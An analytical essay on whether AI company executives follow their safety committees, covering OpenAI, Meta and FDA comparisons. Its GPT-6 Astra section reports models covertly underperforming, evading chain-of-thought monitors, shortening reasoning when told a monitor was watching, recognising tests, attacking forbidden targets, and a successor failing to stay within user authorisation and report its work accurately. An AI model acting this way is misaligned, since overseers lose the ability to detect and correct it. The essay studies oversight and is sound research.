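Outsiders know something about both the safety advice and what the company did with it in perhaps half a dozen decisions, so both sides of the argument over sign-off have few real cases to draw on. The evidence comes from documents the companies published, former employees' recollections, and one side's filings in a lawsuit.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

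Before OpenAI set up the SAG, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, to review new models for serious risks before release. Two disputes about this board date from late 2022, before GPT-4 was public.

Kevin Roose reported the first case in The New York Times, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose he had heard from colleagues that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine, apparently containing GPT-4, in India without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of the model without first getting the board's approval.

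Microsoft went ahead without any advice from the board, so this was not an override. There is also no good evidence that an executive at OpenAI agreed to the test. The episode is better evidence of a third kind of committee failure, besides uninformed assent and override, in which nobody consults the committee.

The second dispute concerns what Altman told OpenAI's directors. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that he told them at a meeting that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey's account is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with allegations Toner made on a podcast, which OpenAI's board rejected.

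If Hagey's account is right, the directors nearly relied on two approvals that did not exist. They found out because one of them asked for documents. The error could have been honest, since three features under review at once are easy to mix up, but it would have misled the directors either way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

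According to OpenAI, the automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who compared the update with the old version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust these results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is the plainest acknowledgment in any company document of a release despite internal doubts, but those doubts were weak advice. The testers were worried mainly about tone and style, and none had named sycophancy as the problem. They were not a committee and made no formal recommendation. OpenAI described the decisions throughout as what "we" decided and named no approver. Sycophancy is also not one of the areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so it would not have decided the outcome of a formal SAG review.

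A careful executive might well have made the same choice, since few people would hold back a product over some testers' uneasy feeling when every measurement was favourable. But the fault itself skewed the measurements. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model will do better in tests of which version users prefer. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have corrected this bias, so the testers' unease was the only evidence free of it.

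OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics looked good, and would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. These commitments give testers' impressions more weight but don't specify who gives the approval.

### Meta's chatbots

The two known cases at Meta concern conversations between chatbots and children. The harm per incident is much smaller than for the harms in OpenAI's framework, but it could affect many more people. In the first case, the advisers gave their approval.

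In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, based on an internal Meta document he had obtained. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say, and it allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

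The word "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with approval by so many people. Either they read the passages and accepted them, or each department reviewed its own part of a very long document and trusted the others with the rest. The second seems more likely, and is an ordinary office example of the problem of many hands. In either case, an executive who followed the reviewers' advice would have approved a bad policy. Horwitz's report does not establish that any senior executive overruled anyone.

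The second case looks much more like an override. In January 2026 Reuters reported on court filings by Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over child safety on its platforms. According to the filings, Meta's safety staff had objected in 2024 to companion chatbots that could engage in romantic or sexual roleplay involving minors. Torrez alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected his staff's recommendations and allowed minors to use the companions. In one internal message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

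Meta replied that the attorney general had cherry-picked documents to give an inaccurate picture, which is a fair caution about any plaintiff's exhibits. Much of the evidence about Zuckerberg's own role is also second-hand, from messages in which employees relayed what he wanted, and a manager may say the boss has already decided in order to end an argument. Still, this is the strongest known case for critics of executive approval, because it includes a stated objection from advisers and a named executive. If the filings are accurate, Zuckerberg knew about the objection and went ahead.

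### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the best documented of these decisions and the first in which the company had to apply its rules for models with Critical capability.

In July, before OpenAI had said anything about Astra, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quoted critics who thought another unreleased OpenAI model had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the critics, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked on its own over a weekend and had combined several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. If Johnson was right, OpenAI should have applied its strictest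 rules to that model, some weeks before it invoked them for Astra.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Altman said the company still planned to release Astra but would need longer to do it safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 79*.

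On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later the company released it, first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme called Daybreak. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days".

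The designation itself counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes how the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

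An outside evaluator, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to keep the model at the lower High level, but it did not. By September, however, it had already built the stronger safeguards, so the designation was less of a burden than it would have been a month earlier.

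#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rules for Critical models

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not published the update when it released Astra. This was perhaps not a breach, since OpenAI had stated an expectation and not made a promise. However, the executive was approving the first Critical release under rules that OpenAI had just described as too narrow in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

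OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards was firmer. What the company did in August was less than a complete halt:

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| Astra training and evaluation that met the new security controls | Continued |
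| Astra work that did not meet them | Paused until it did; a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back until 28 August |

The two-week pause is the part that most resembles a halt. In its September account, OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident. It was not a response to the finding about Astra. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold in September.

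OpenAI could argue that the required halt may have lasted no time at all. Specifying safeguards requires less than having them all in place, and OpenAI listed new controls the same day it announced the finding. It also did not formally designate Astra as Critical until September.

That reading makes the rule nearly worthless, since a company could satisfy it by publishing a list. It also fits badly with OpenAI's statement on 18 August that it had spent the weeks since the Hugging Face incident defining stronger security requirements and had "started implementing" them. Some work on Astra took place during those weeks. OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards at length in the system card but has not published a general Critical standard for checking them. The fairest verdict is probably that OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing down substantially, but did not do what a strict reader of its rule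 would have expected.

Who interprets a rule matters for sign-off, because when the meaning of "halt" or "specified" is open to dispute, the executive the rule is supposed to restrain can settle it.

#### What the SAG recommended

In the system card's only sentence on the decision, OpenAI writes that its internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for the public launch. The card does not include the SAG's recommendation or the name of the person who approved the release.

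The sentence doesn't establish that the SAG and the executive agreed, though that is the natural reading. It would also be true if the SAG had asked for another month of tests and the executive had refused, or if the SAG had attached conditions. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The SAG can recommend this kind of targeted restriction, but there is no public way to tell whether the SAG or someone else proposed it.

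This matters more than it would for a routine release because a committee could have had reason to disagree about Astra. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, researchers told each model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could see only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

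Most of these tests included explicit instructions to evade the monitor. In one that didn't, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

If a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area and also shows an ability to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the case for those safeguards to be robust to that ability. So the SAG should have had to decide whether the case for Astra was robust enough.

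The argument for releasing Astra is roughly that, although it can evade some monitors, it seldom seems inclined to misbehave. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. In most of the sabotage tests, monitors that could see everything Astra did caught it nearly every time. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it confident in releasing the model.

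The counterargument is that good behaviour in tests is least informative when a model can recognise tests. In 8.83% of the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute examined Astra before release and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

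A sensible committee could have recommended for or against approving Astra. OpenAI also says that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, which suggests that people argued about where to set the limit. It has not published the limit. An executive accepted a real residual risk when approving Astra, and the most important fact missing from the record is whether the SAG supported that decision.

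### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had problems with staying within what users had authorised and with how it reported on its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

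Defenders of executive approval could cite this case because a leading company held back a finished model on safety grounds, but neither Jain's statement nor the reporting establishes who made the decision. There are at least three possibilities, with quite different implications.

The SAG may have found the safeguards insufficient, and the executive may have accepted its advice. That would show an executive following a committee at some commercial cost, but a committee with a binding vote would have produced the same result. Alternatively, the safety staff may have stopped the model earlier. OpenAI had introduced alignment tests over the summer that could block a model even from internal use. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed a comparable test before release, there may have been no recommendation for an executive to sign. The case would show an executive being stricter than the advisers, as defenders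 say executives can be, only if the SAG was willing to release the model and the executive refused.

Jain explained the decision, which is weak evidence for one of the first two possibilities. Companies usually let the responsible department speak for a decision, but they also like to have a safety official announce a safety decision, whoever made it. In any case, the executive formally made the choice.

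The circumstances also made restraint easier than usual. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI was withholding an improvement rather than its only competitive product. A few days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites, and executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A release that went wrong that week would have been unusually damaging. These circumstances don't make the safety reasons insincere, but they make the decision a poor guide to what an executive would do with a flagship model, a competitor close behind and no outside scrutiny.

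Outside experts consulted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, was glad that a company would stop a release over failed tests, but added in the centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car with unreliable brakes and found it odd that anyone would debate the matter. He also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the choice was hard or obvious for the executive or whoever else made it.

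### What the record cannot show

Set side by side, the cases have a gap in nearly every row.

| Case | Safety advice | Who decided | Result | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | None sought beforehand | Microsoft | Test went ahead | Press report, later admitted by Microsoft |
| Additions to GPT-4, 2022 | One of three approved | Unclear | Directors asked for proof | Journalist's account |
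| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Informal unease among testers | OpenAI; nobody named | Released, then withdrawn | Company post-mortem |
| Meta's chatbot rules, reported 2025 | Approved by several departments | No senior executive identified | Adopted, later amended | Internal document, confirmed by Meta |
| Meta's companion chatbots, 2024 | Safety staff objected | Allegedly Zuckerberg | Minors had access | Court filings, disputed by Meta |
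| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unpublished | OpenAI leadership; nobody named | Released after a delay | Company system card |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unpublished | Unclear | Withheld | Company statement |

The evidence is weaker than either side's rhetoric suggests. The table has no confirmed case of an executive going ahead with a release that a formal safety committee had advised against, and no confirmed case of the reverse. Only the case of Meta's companions has a definite objection, a named executive and a release, and that evidence comes from a plaintiff.

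Overrides may be more common than the publicly known cases suggest. Suppose one company overrides its advisers twice in 100 release decisions, and both overrides become public. A second company overrides its advisers 20 times, but only two of those become public. Outsiders would see two overrides at each company. Estimating the override rate from known cases would require knowing how many recommendations were made and what share of overrides became public.

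The leaks are also a biased sample. Outsiders tend to hear about a release over objections when it goes badly, when an employee leaves angry, or when a court orders the company to hand over its messages. An override that did no visible harm has no such route to the public. Restraint becomes public more easily, because a company that holds a model back has good reason to announce it. But the company has little reason to reveal whether the safety staff talked the executive out of the release or the executive talked them out of it. Decisions on which they agreed from the start may well be the majority, but they don't make the news.

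These biases skew the record in different directions, and there is no good way to tell which is stronger. Nearly all the cases also come from two companies, one of which publishes far more about its procedures than most of its competitors do. A company that published nothing and had no former employees willing to talk would have no known overrides, even if some had occurred.

Much of the missing information is probably in OpenAI's records of the SAG's decisions. Someone with access could count how often the executive departed from the SAG's recommendations, and whether each departure was more or less cautious. The company could publish that count without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could also state in each system card whether the release followed the SAG's recommendation, which would have answered the main question about GPT-6 Astra.

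## What a high rate of agreement shows

Suppose OpenAI published such a count, and the executive had followed the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) on all 30 releases. Critics would call the sign-off a rubber stamp, and the company would presumably reply that it has good advisers. Either could be right, because how often a careful executive overrides advice depends on how often the advice is wrong, which the count doesn't show.

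### How many overrides to expect

Suppose a share q of recommendations are wrong, meaning that someone with all the facts would have decided otherwise, and the executive catches a share d of those errors. The executive then overrides a share qd of all recommendations, and the chance of n recommendations in a row without an override is (1 − qd)ⁿ.

If the SAG errs in 2% of cases and a careful executive catches 80% of those errors, the override rate is 1.6%, and there is about a 62% chance that 30 releases will pass with no overrides. An executive who signs without reading never overrides. If the two kinds of executive seemed equally likely at first, 30 releases with no overrides should raise the odds that the executive is careless to only about 1.6 to 1. But if the SAG errs in 20% of cases, the careful executive has only about a 0.5% chance of making no overrides, and the odds of carelessness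 rise to nearly 190 to 1.

| Share of errors the executive catches | Chance of 30 releases without an override if 2% of advice is wrong | The same if 20% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 89% | 29% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.5% |

Even with poor advisers, an executive who catches one error in five has a 29% chance of agreeing with every recommendation. So a record of complete agreement can be strong evidence that the executive is not diligent, but it doesn't establish whether they catch no errors or only a few.

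Thirty releases is also a generous number, since David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for only 12 frontier launches at OpenAI. Over 12 releases, the careful executive would have a clean record 82% of the time with the better advisers and 12% of the time with the worse ones. With the better advisers, the chance of a clean record would not fall below 5% until the 186th release.

The formula assumes that the executive never overrides sound advice. If they override a share f of sound recommendations, the override rate becomes qd + (1 − q)f. With q at 2%, d at 80% and f at 5%, the executive overrides the committee in 6.5% of releases, and about three quarters of those overrides are mistakes. A company could therefore cite a healthy-looking override rate even if its executive has worse judgment than the committee.

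### How often the FDA follows its advisers

No AI company publishes figures of this kind. The best data on how often a decision-maker agrees with its expert committees come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of mostly outside experts to vote on some drugs and medical devices. The votes are public and don't bind the agency.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 advisory committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases. It was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of these disagreements (62) and more lenient in the rest (21), according to counts reported in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

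Most of this imbalance comes from how the committees voted, which weakens it as evidence that the person at the top adds caution. The committees gave many more favourable recommendations than unfavourable ones, so the FDA had more opportunities to be stricter. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the agency departed from both kinds of vote at similar rates. It was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. Much of the strictness also only delayed approval, since 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA turned down against advice later won it.

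On safety measures for products already on sale, however, such as new warnings or withdrawal, the FDA did not follow the advice after 13 of 27 votes. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had not taken a recommended safety measure within a year. An approver can evidently be cautious about releasing a product but slow to act once it is on the market.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found closer agreement on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. Their figures for new drugs also show how much the apparent direction of disagreement depends on the date of the count.

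| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

The FDA looks more cautious than its advisory committees after one year, the limit Zhang and her co-authors used, but more permissive with longer follow-up. Daval and colleagues caution that many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged, so not all of them were clear overrides. The same problem would arise if an AI company held a model back for a month and then released it. Anyone counting overrides there would have to set the time limit in advance and record whether anything had changed before the release.

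The FDA disagreed with its drug advisers about 12% of the time. If an AI executive disagreed with the SAG at that rate, a run of 30 agreements would have roughly a 2% chance. This comparison somewhat overstates how suspicious such a run would be, because the FDA chooses which questions to put to a committee and tends to pick difficult ones. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The SAG is supposed to review every covered release, including easy ones, so its executive should have fewer reasons to disagree. In the FDA data, disagreement was more common when the committee itself was split.

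The power to choose the questions can also distort the agreement rate. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites the investment bank Jefferies' finding that the agency went against 3 of 7 votes that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. At the old rate, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the time, so the increase may be chance. It is more telling that the FDA then held no drug advisory meeting for nine months, until 30 April 2026, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

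An agreement rate leaves out decisions made without a vote. For the same reason, an honest count at OpenAI would have to list any releases on which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave no recommendation.

### An override towards release: aducanumab

The FDA's best-known recent override concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped its two late-stage trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. On further analysis, only one of the trials had met its main goal. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

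The FDA explained its decision the same day. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memo to the committee's chair, wrote that the agency had used a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route allows the FDA to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brain typical of the disease, and the FDA judged that this would probably slow patients' decline. Cavazzoni, in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, stressed how few treatments patients had. She added that Biogen would have to run another trial and that the FDA could remove the drug from the market if it did not work.

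Three committee members resigned within days of the FDA's approval of Aduhelm. Joel Perlmutter had voted no, and David Knopman had not sat on the voting panel, according to pharmaphorum's *Double resignation over Aduhelm approval depletes FDA's CNS adcomm*. Aaron Kesselheim, the last to resign, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval* reports that the three made up a third of the panel's members from outside government.

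The FDA could say that it never contradicted its advisers, but this is a weak defence. The committee had answered a question about the trial results, while the agency approved the drug for its effect on the plaques. Cavazzoni pointed out that the committee had not discussed accelerated approval, but Alzforum reports that FDA officials had explicitly told the meeting this route was not under consideration. The agency could have reconvened the panel and asked about the plaques. In the years that Daval and colleagues studied, it took a new drug back to a committee for another vote only eight times.

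*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, contains details that a count of votes would not reveal. FDA staff and Biogen had written a joint briefing document for the advisers. The agency's statisticians, who doubted the data, saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. In April 2021 an internal council of experts gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. The FDA had spent nine months reviewing the drug for ordinary approval, but it then switched to a different approval route and approved the drug after about three weeks' review.

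The FDA heard objections from its outside advisers, its own statisticians and an internal council, then adopted a standard the drug could meet. The law provides that standard for serious diseases with few treatments, and an internal FDA review found the contacts with Biogen appropriate, though not the joint document. Still, approving the drug on grounds the advisers had not considered seems worse than openly disagreeing with them.

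Outsiders can argue about aducanumab because the vote was public, unlike the SAG's advice on GPT-6 Astra.

### Changes made before the final decision

Near-total agreement can also hide a lot of disagreement that the parties settled earlier. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews US government requests for intelligence surveillance and works mostly in secret, is known for approving over 99% of applications. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, responded to the charge that this made it a rubber stamp.

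Walton (2013) explained to senators that the 99% covers only final applications. The government usually sends the court a near-final draft at least a week ahead. A court lawyer checks it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge, including any weaknesses. The lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it. The 99% excludes applications dropped at this stage.

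Walton wrote that 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013 involved substantive changes as a result of the court's questions or actions, excluding typographical corrections. He conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that Walton's figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of changes the court had demanded. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that Walton's letter could also support the accusation that the court worked too closely with the government, since its staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. Both objections are fair. A quarter of applications could have changed because judges refused to allow unjustified surveillance, or because court staff helped the government write better applications. Walton's figure does show that a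 99% approval rate didn't mean the court was indifferent to 99% of applications, but it doesn't show that the court was strict.

Ordinary American courts approve an even higher share of wiretap requests. Walton cited five refusals among 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. Applicants who know roughly what a judge will accept rarely submit anything else.

A table of outcomes can record an approval without showing the objections raised or the changes ordered. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that gave analysts access to Americans' communications without the required safeguards, and reportedly ordered the government to rebuild them. It still authorised another year of collection, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government had not published the ruling by late October, more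 than a month after the legal deadline.

At an AI company, bargaining can happen at two points. The SAG may get the product team to change its plan before making a recommendation, and the executive may get the SAG to change the recommendation before signing it. Changes to the product team's plan reflect the SAG's work and are no evidence that the executive did anything. If OpenAI announced that a quarter of its release plans had changed during review, it would matter a great deal whether the SAG or the executive had asked for the changes.

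### Advisers who expect a certain answer

Advisers can also adjust their advice to what they expect the executive to accept. Suppose the SAG's members privately believe that ten of 100 releases should be delayed, and the executive would accept four of those delays and refuse six. If the members say what they think, there will be six overrides. If they can predict the executive's answers and dislike being overruled, they will recommend only the four delays, and the executive will agree with all 100 recommendations. The record will include four delays accepted on the committee's advice, but the executive's unstated preferences will have decided the other six cases.

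A more general version takes uncertainty into account. Suppose an adviser gains v if the executive accepts an objection and loses c if the executive rejects it, whether in standing, goodwill or the chance of reappointment. If the probability of acceptance is a, objecting is worthwhile only if a × v exceeds (1 − a) × c, so a must exceed c/(v + c). If the loss equals the gain, advisers will object when the chance of acceptance is better than even. If the loss is three times the gain, they will object only when the chance is above 75%, and the executive will override fewer than a quarter of the objections they raise. Increasing the loss from a rejected objection therefore reduces overrides even if the executive's own views stay the same.

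Daval and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the FDA's high agreement rate, since advisers may accurately predict what the agency was going to do anyway. Another is that the agency may organise the committee in a way that favours the answer it wants. The aducanumab vote suggests that both effects have limits. The panel had a briefing document that the FDA had written with the manufacturer, and its members must have known roughly which way the agency's neurology office leaned, yet none voted yes. But the FDA's outside experts have careers elsewhere and vote in public, where a dissent may even help their reputations. The SAG's members have neither advantage, so c is probably much higher for them.

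Anticipation can be a good sign. If an executive regularly refuses releases with weak evidence, product teams will stop proposing them and the SAG will stop endorsing them. Eventually the executive will have nothing to refuse, and their record will look the same as that of someone who signs everything. But the executive will have improved the advice, which lowers q in the earlier calculation.

### Records that would settle the matter

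To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know what happened before the final recommendation. The most useful document would be a dated first draft, written before anyone had discussed the release with the executive. If the committee asked for another month of tests in the draft but not in the final version, the investigator could look for the reason. New evidence would be a good reason, but a message about the launch date would suggest that the committee had anticipated what the executive wanted or had been pressured.

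Submissions that the executive returned with questions would be the best sign of active checking, particularly if the questions led to new tests or a different conclusion. Records of release conditions are useful only if they note who proposed each one, since adding a restriction is different from accepting one the SAG proposed. Agreement with advice to wait should also be recorded separately from approval of a release. If the SAG advised against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and the executive agreed, an agreement rate alone would count that decision the same way as a routine approval.

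Official files can preserve dissent. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the documents that the agency published for 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. It found at least one disagreement among reviewers or between reviewers and leadership in 42 cases (24%). In 12 of these, the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug, and the FDA attached further study requirements or a risk-management plan to 11 of those approvals. The files cover only approved drugs, so they omit any case in which objectors prevented approval.

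Such files are easy to lose. MacGregor and colleagues worried that the FDA's move from separate reviews by each discipline to a single integrated review would leave out disagreements. Informal contacts are even more likely to go unrecorded. In the aducanumab investigation, staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce identified at least 66 calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen that nobody had officially recorded. If an AI company kept every draft, its staff might make their frankest arguments by phone instead. The surveillance court partly addresses this problem by making the record useful to the people who write it. It keeps the lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on each application so that the next judge can consult them if the government asks for a renewal.

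OpenAI has promised to keep records of the SAG's work, but they would not necessarily include first drafts, individual members' views or the executive's questions.

Even complete files would leave q unknown, because they would not include errors that nobody noticed. Someone independent of the SAG and the executive would have to estimate q by re-examining a sample of past recommendations, including ones that everyone agreed on, using only the evidence available at the time. OpenAI's new outside evaluators might be able to do this. A company could also measure d by occasionally giving the executive a draft recommendation with a serious mistake planted in it and checking whether the executive signs it.

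## What executives read before they approve

An executive can catch a mistake in a committee's advice only if they know enough to recognise it, which depends on what information they receive and whether they have time to study it. In a well-known economic model of this problem, a person with the right to refuse a proposal often does best to accept it on trust.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At first, neither knows what any project is worth to them. Each puts effort into finding out and learns either everything or nothing. The superior learns everything with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

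If the superior knows what the projects are worth, she chooses the one she prefers and can ignore the subordinate's proposal. If she has learned nothing, she accepts his proposal. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he knows what the projects are worth and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she knows and e is the probability that he does.

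Suppose a chief executive understands the evidence on a release in 10% of cases (E = 0.1) and the safety committee understands it in 90% (e = 0.9). The executive has formal authority in every case but decides from their own knowledge in 10% of them. The committee has real authority in 81% of cases, because the executive doesn't understand the evidence in 90% of cases and the committee understands it in 90% of those (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). In the other 9%, neither understands the evidence.

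Aghion and Tirole assume that no project goes ahead when both superior and subordinate are ignorant. Each would suffer badly from at least one of the projects, so an ignorant subordinate would rather admit ignorance than recommend one at random. But at an AI company with a launch date, the committee may feel obliged to recommend something even when it has too little evidence. If it recommends release and the executive accepts, the release goes ahead without anyone understanding it.

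Accepting a proposal on trust can still be rational. Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth B to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. If B is 100 and α is 0.8, a superior who accepts a proposal she hasn't understood can expect 80. If she refuses it she gets nothing, and if she picks a project herself she may pick a disastrous one. Over all cases, and before accounting for her time, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB = 10 + 64.8 = 74.8. If she refused every proposal she hadn't understood, she could expect only 10.

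This respectable defence of signing on trust assumes, in the basic model, that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior, which suits ordinary business better than dangerous technology. Aghion and Tirole also sketch a variation in which one project would cause her a loss. She can then use her formal authority even when she knows nothing about the projects, by refusing to accept anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can check at once and at no cost, because soft information, which she can't check, is only a suggestion.

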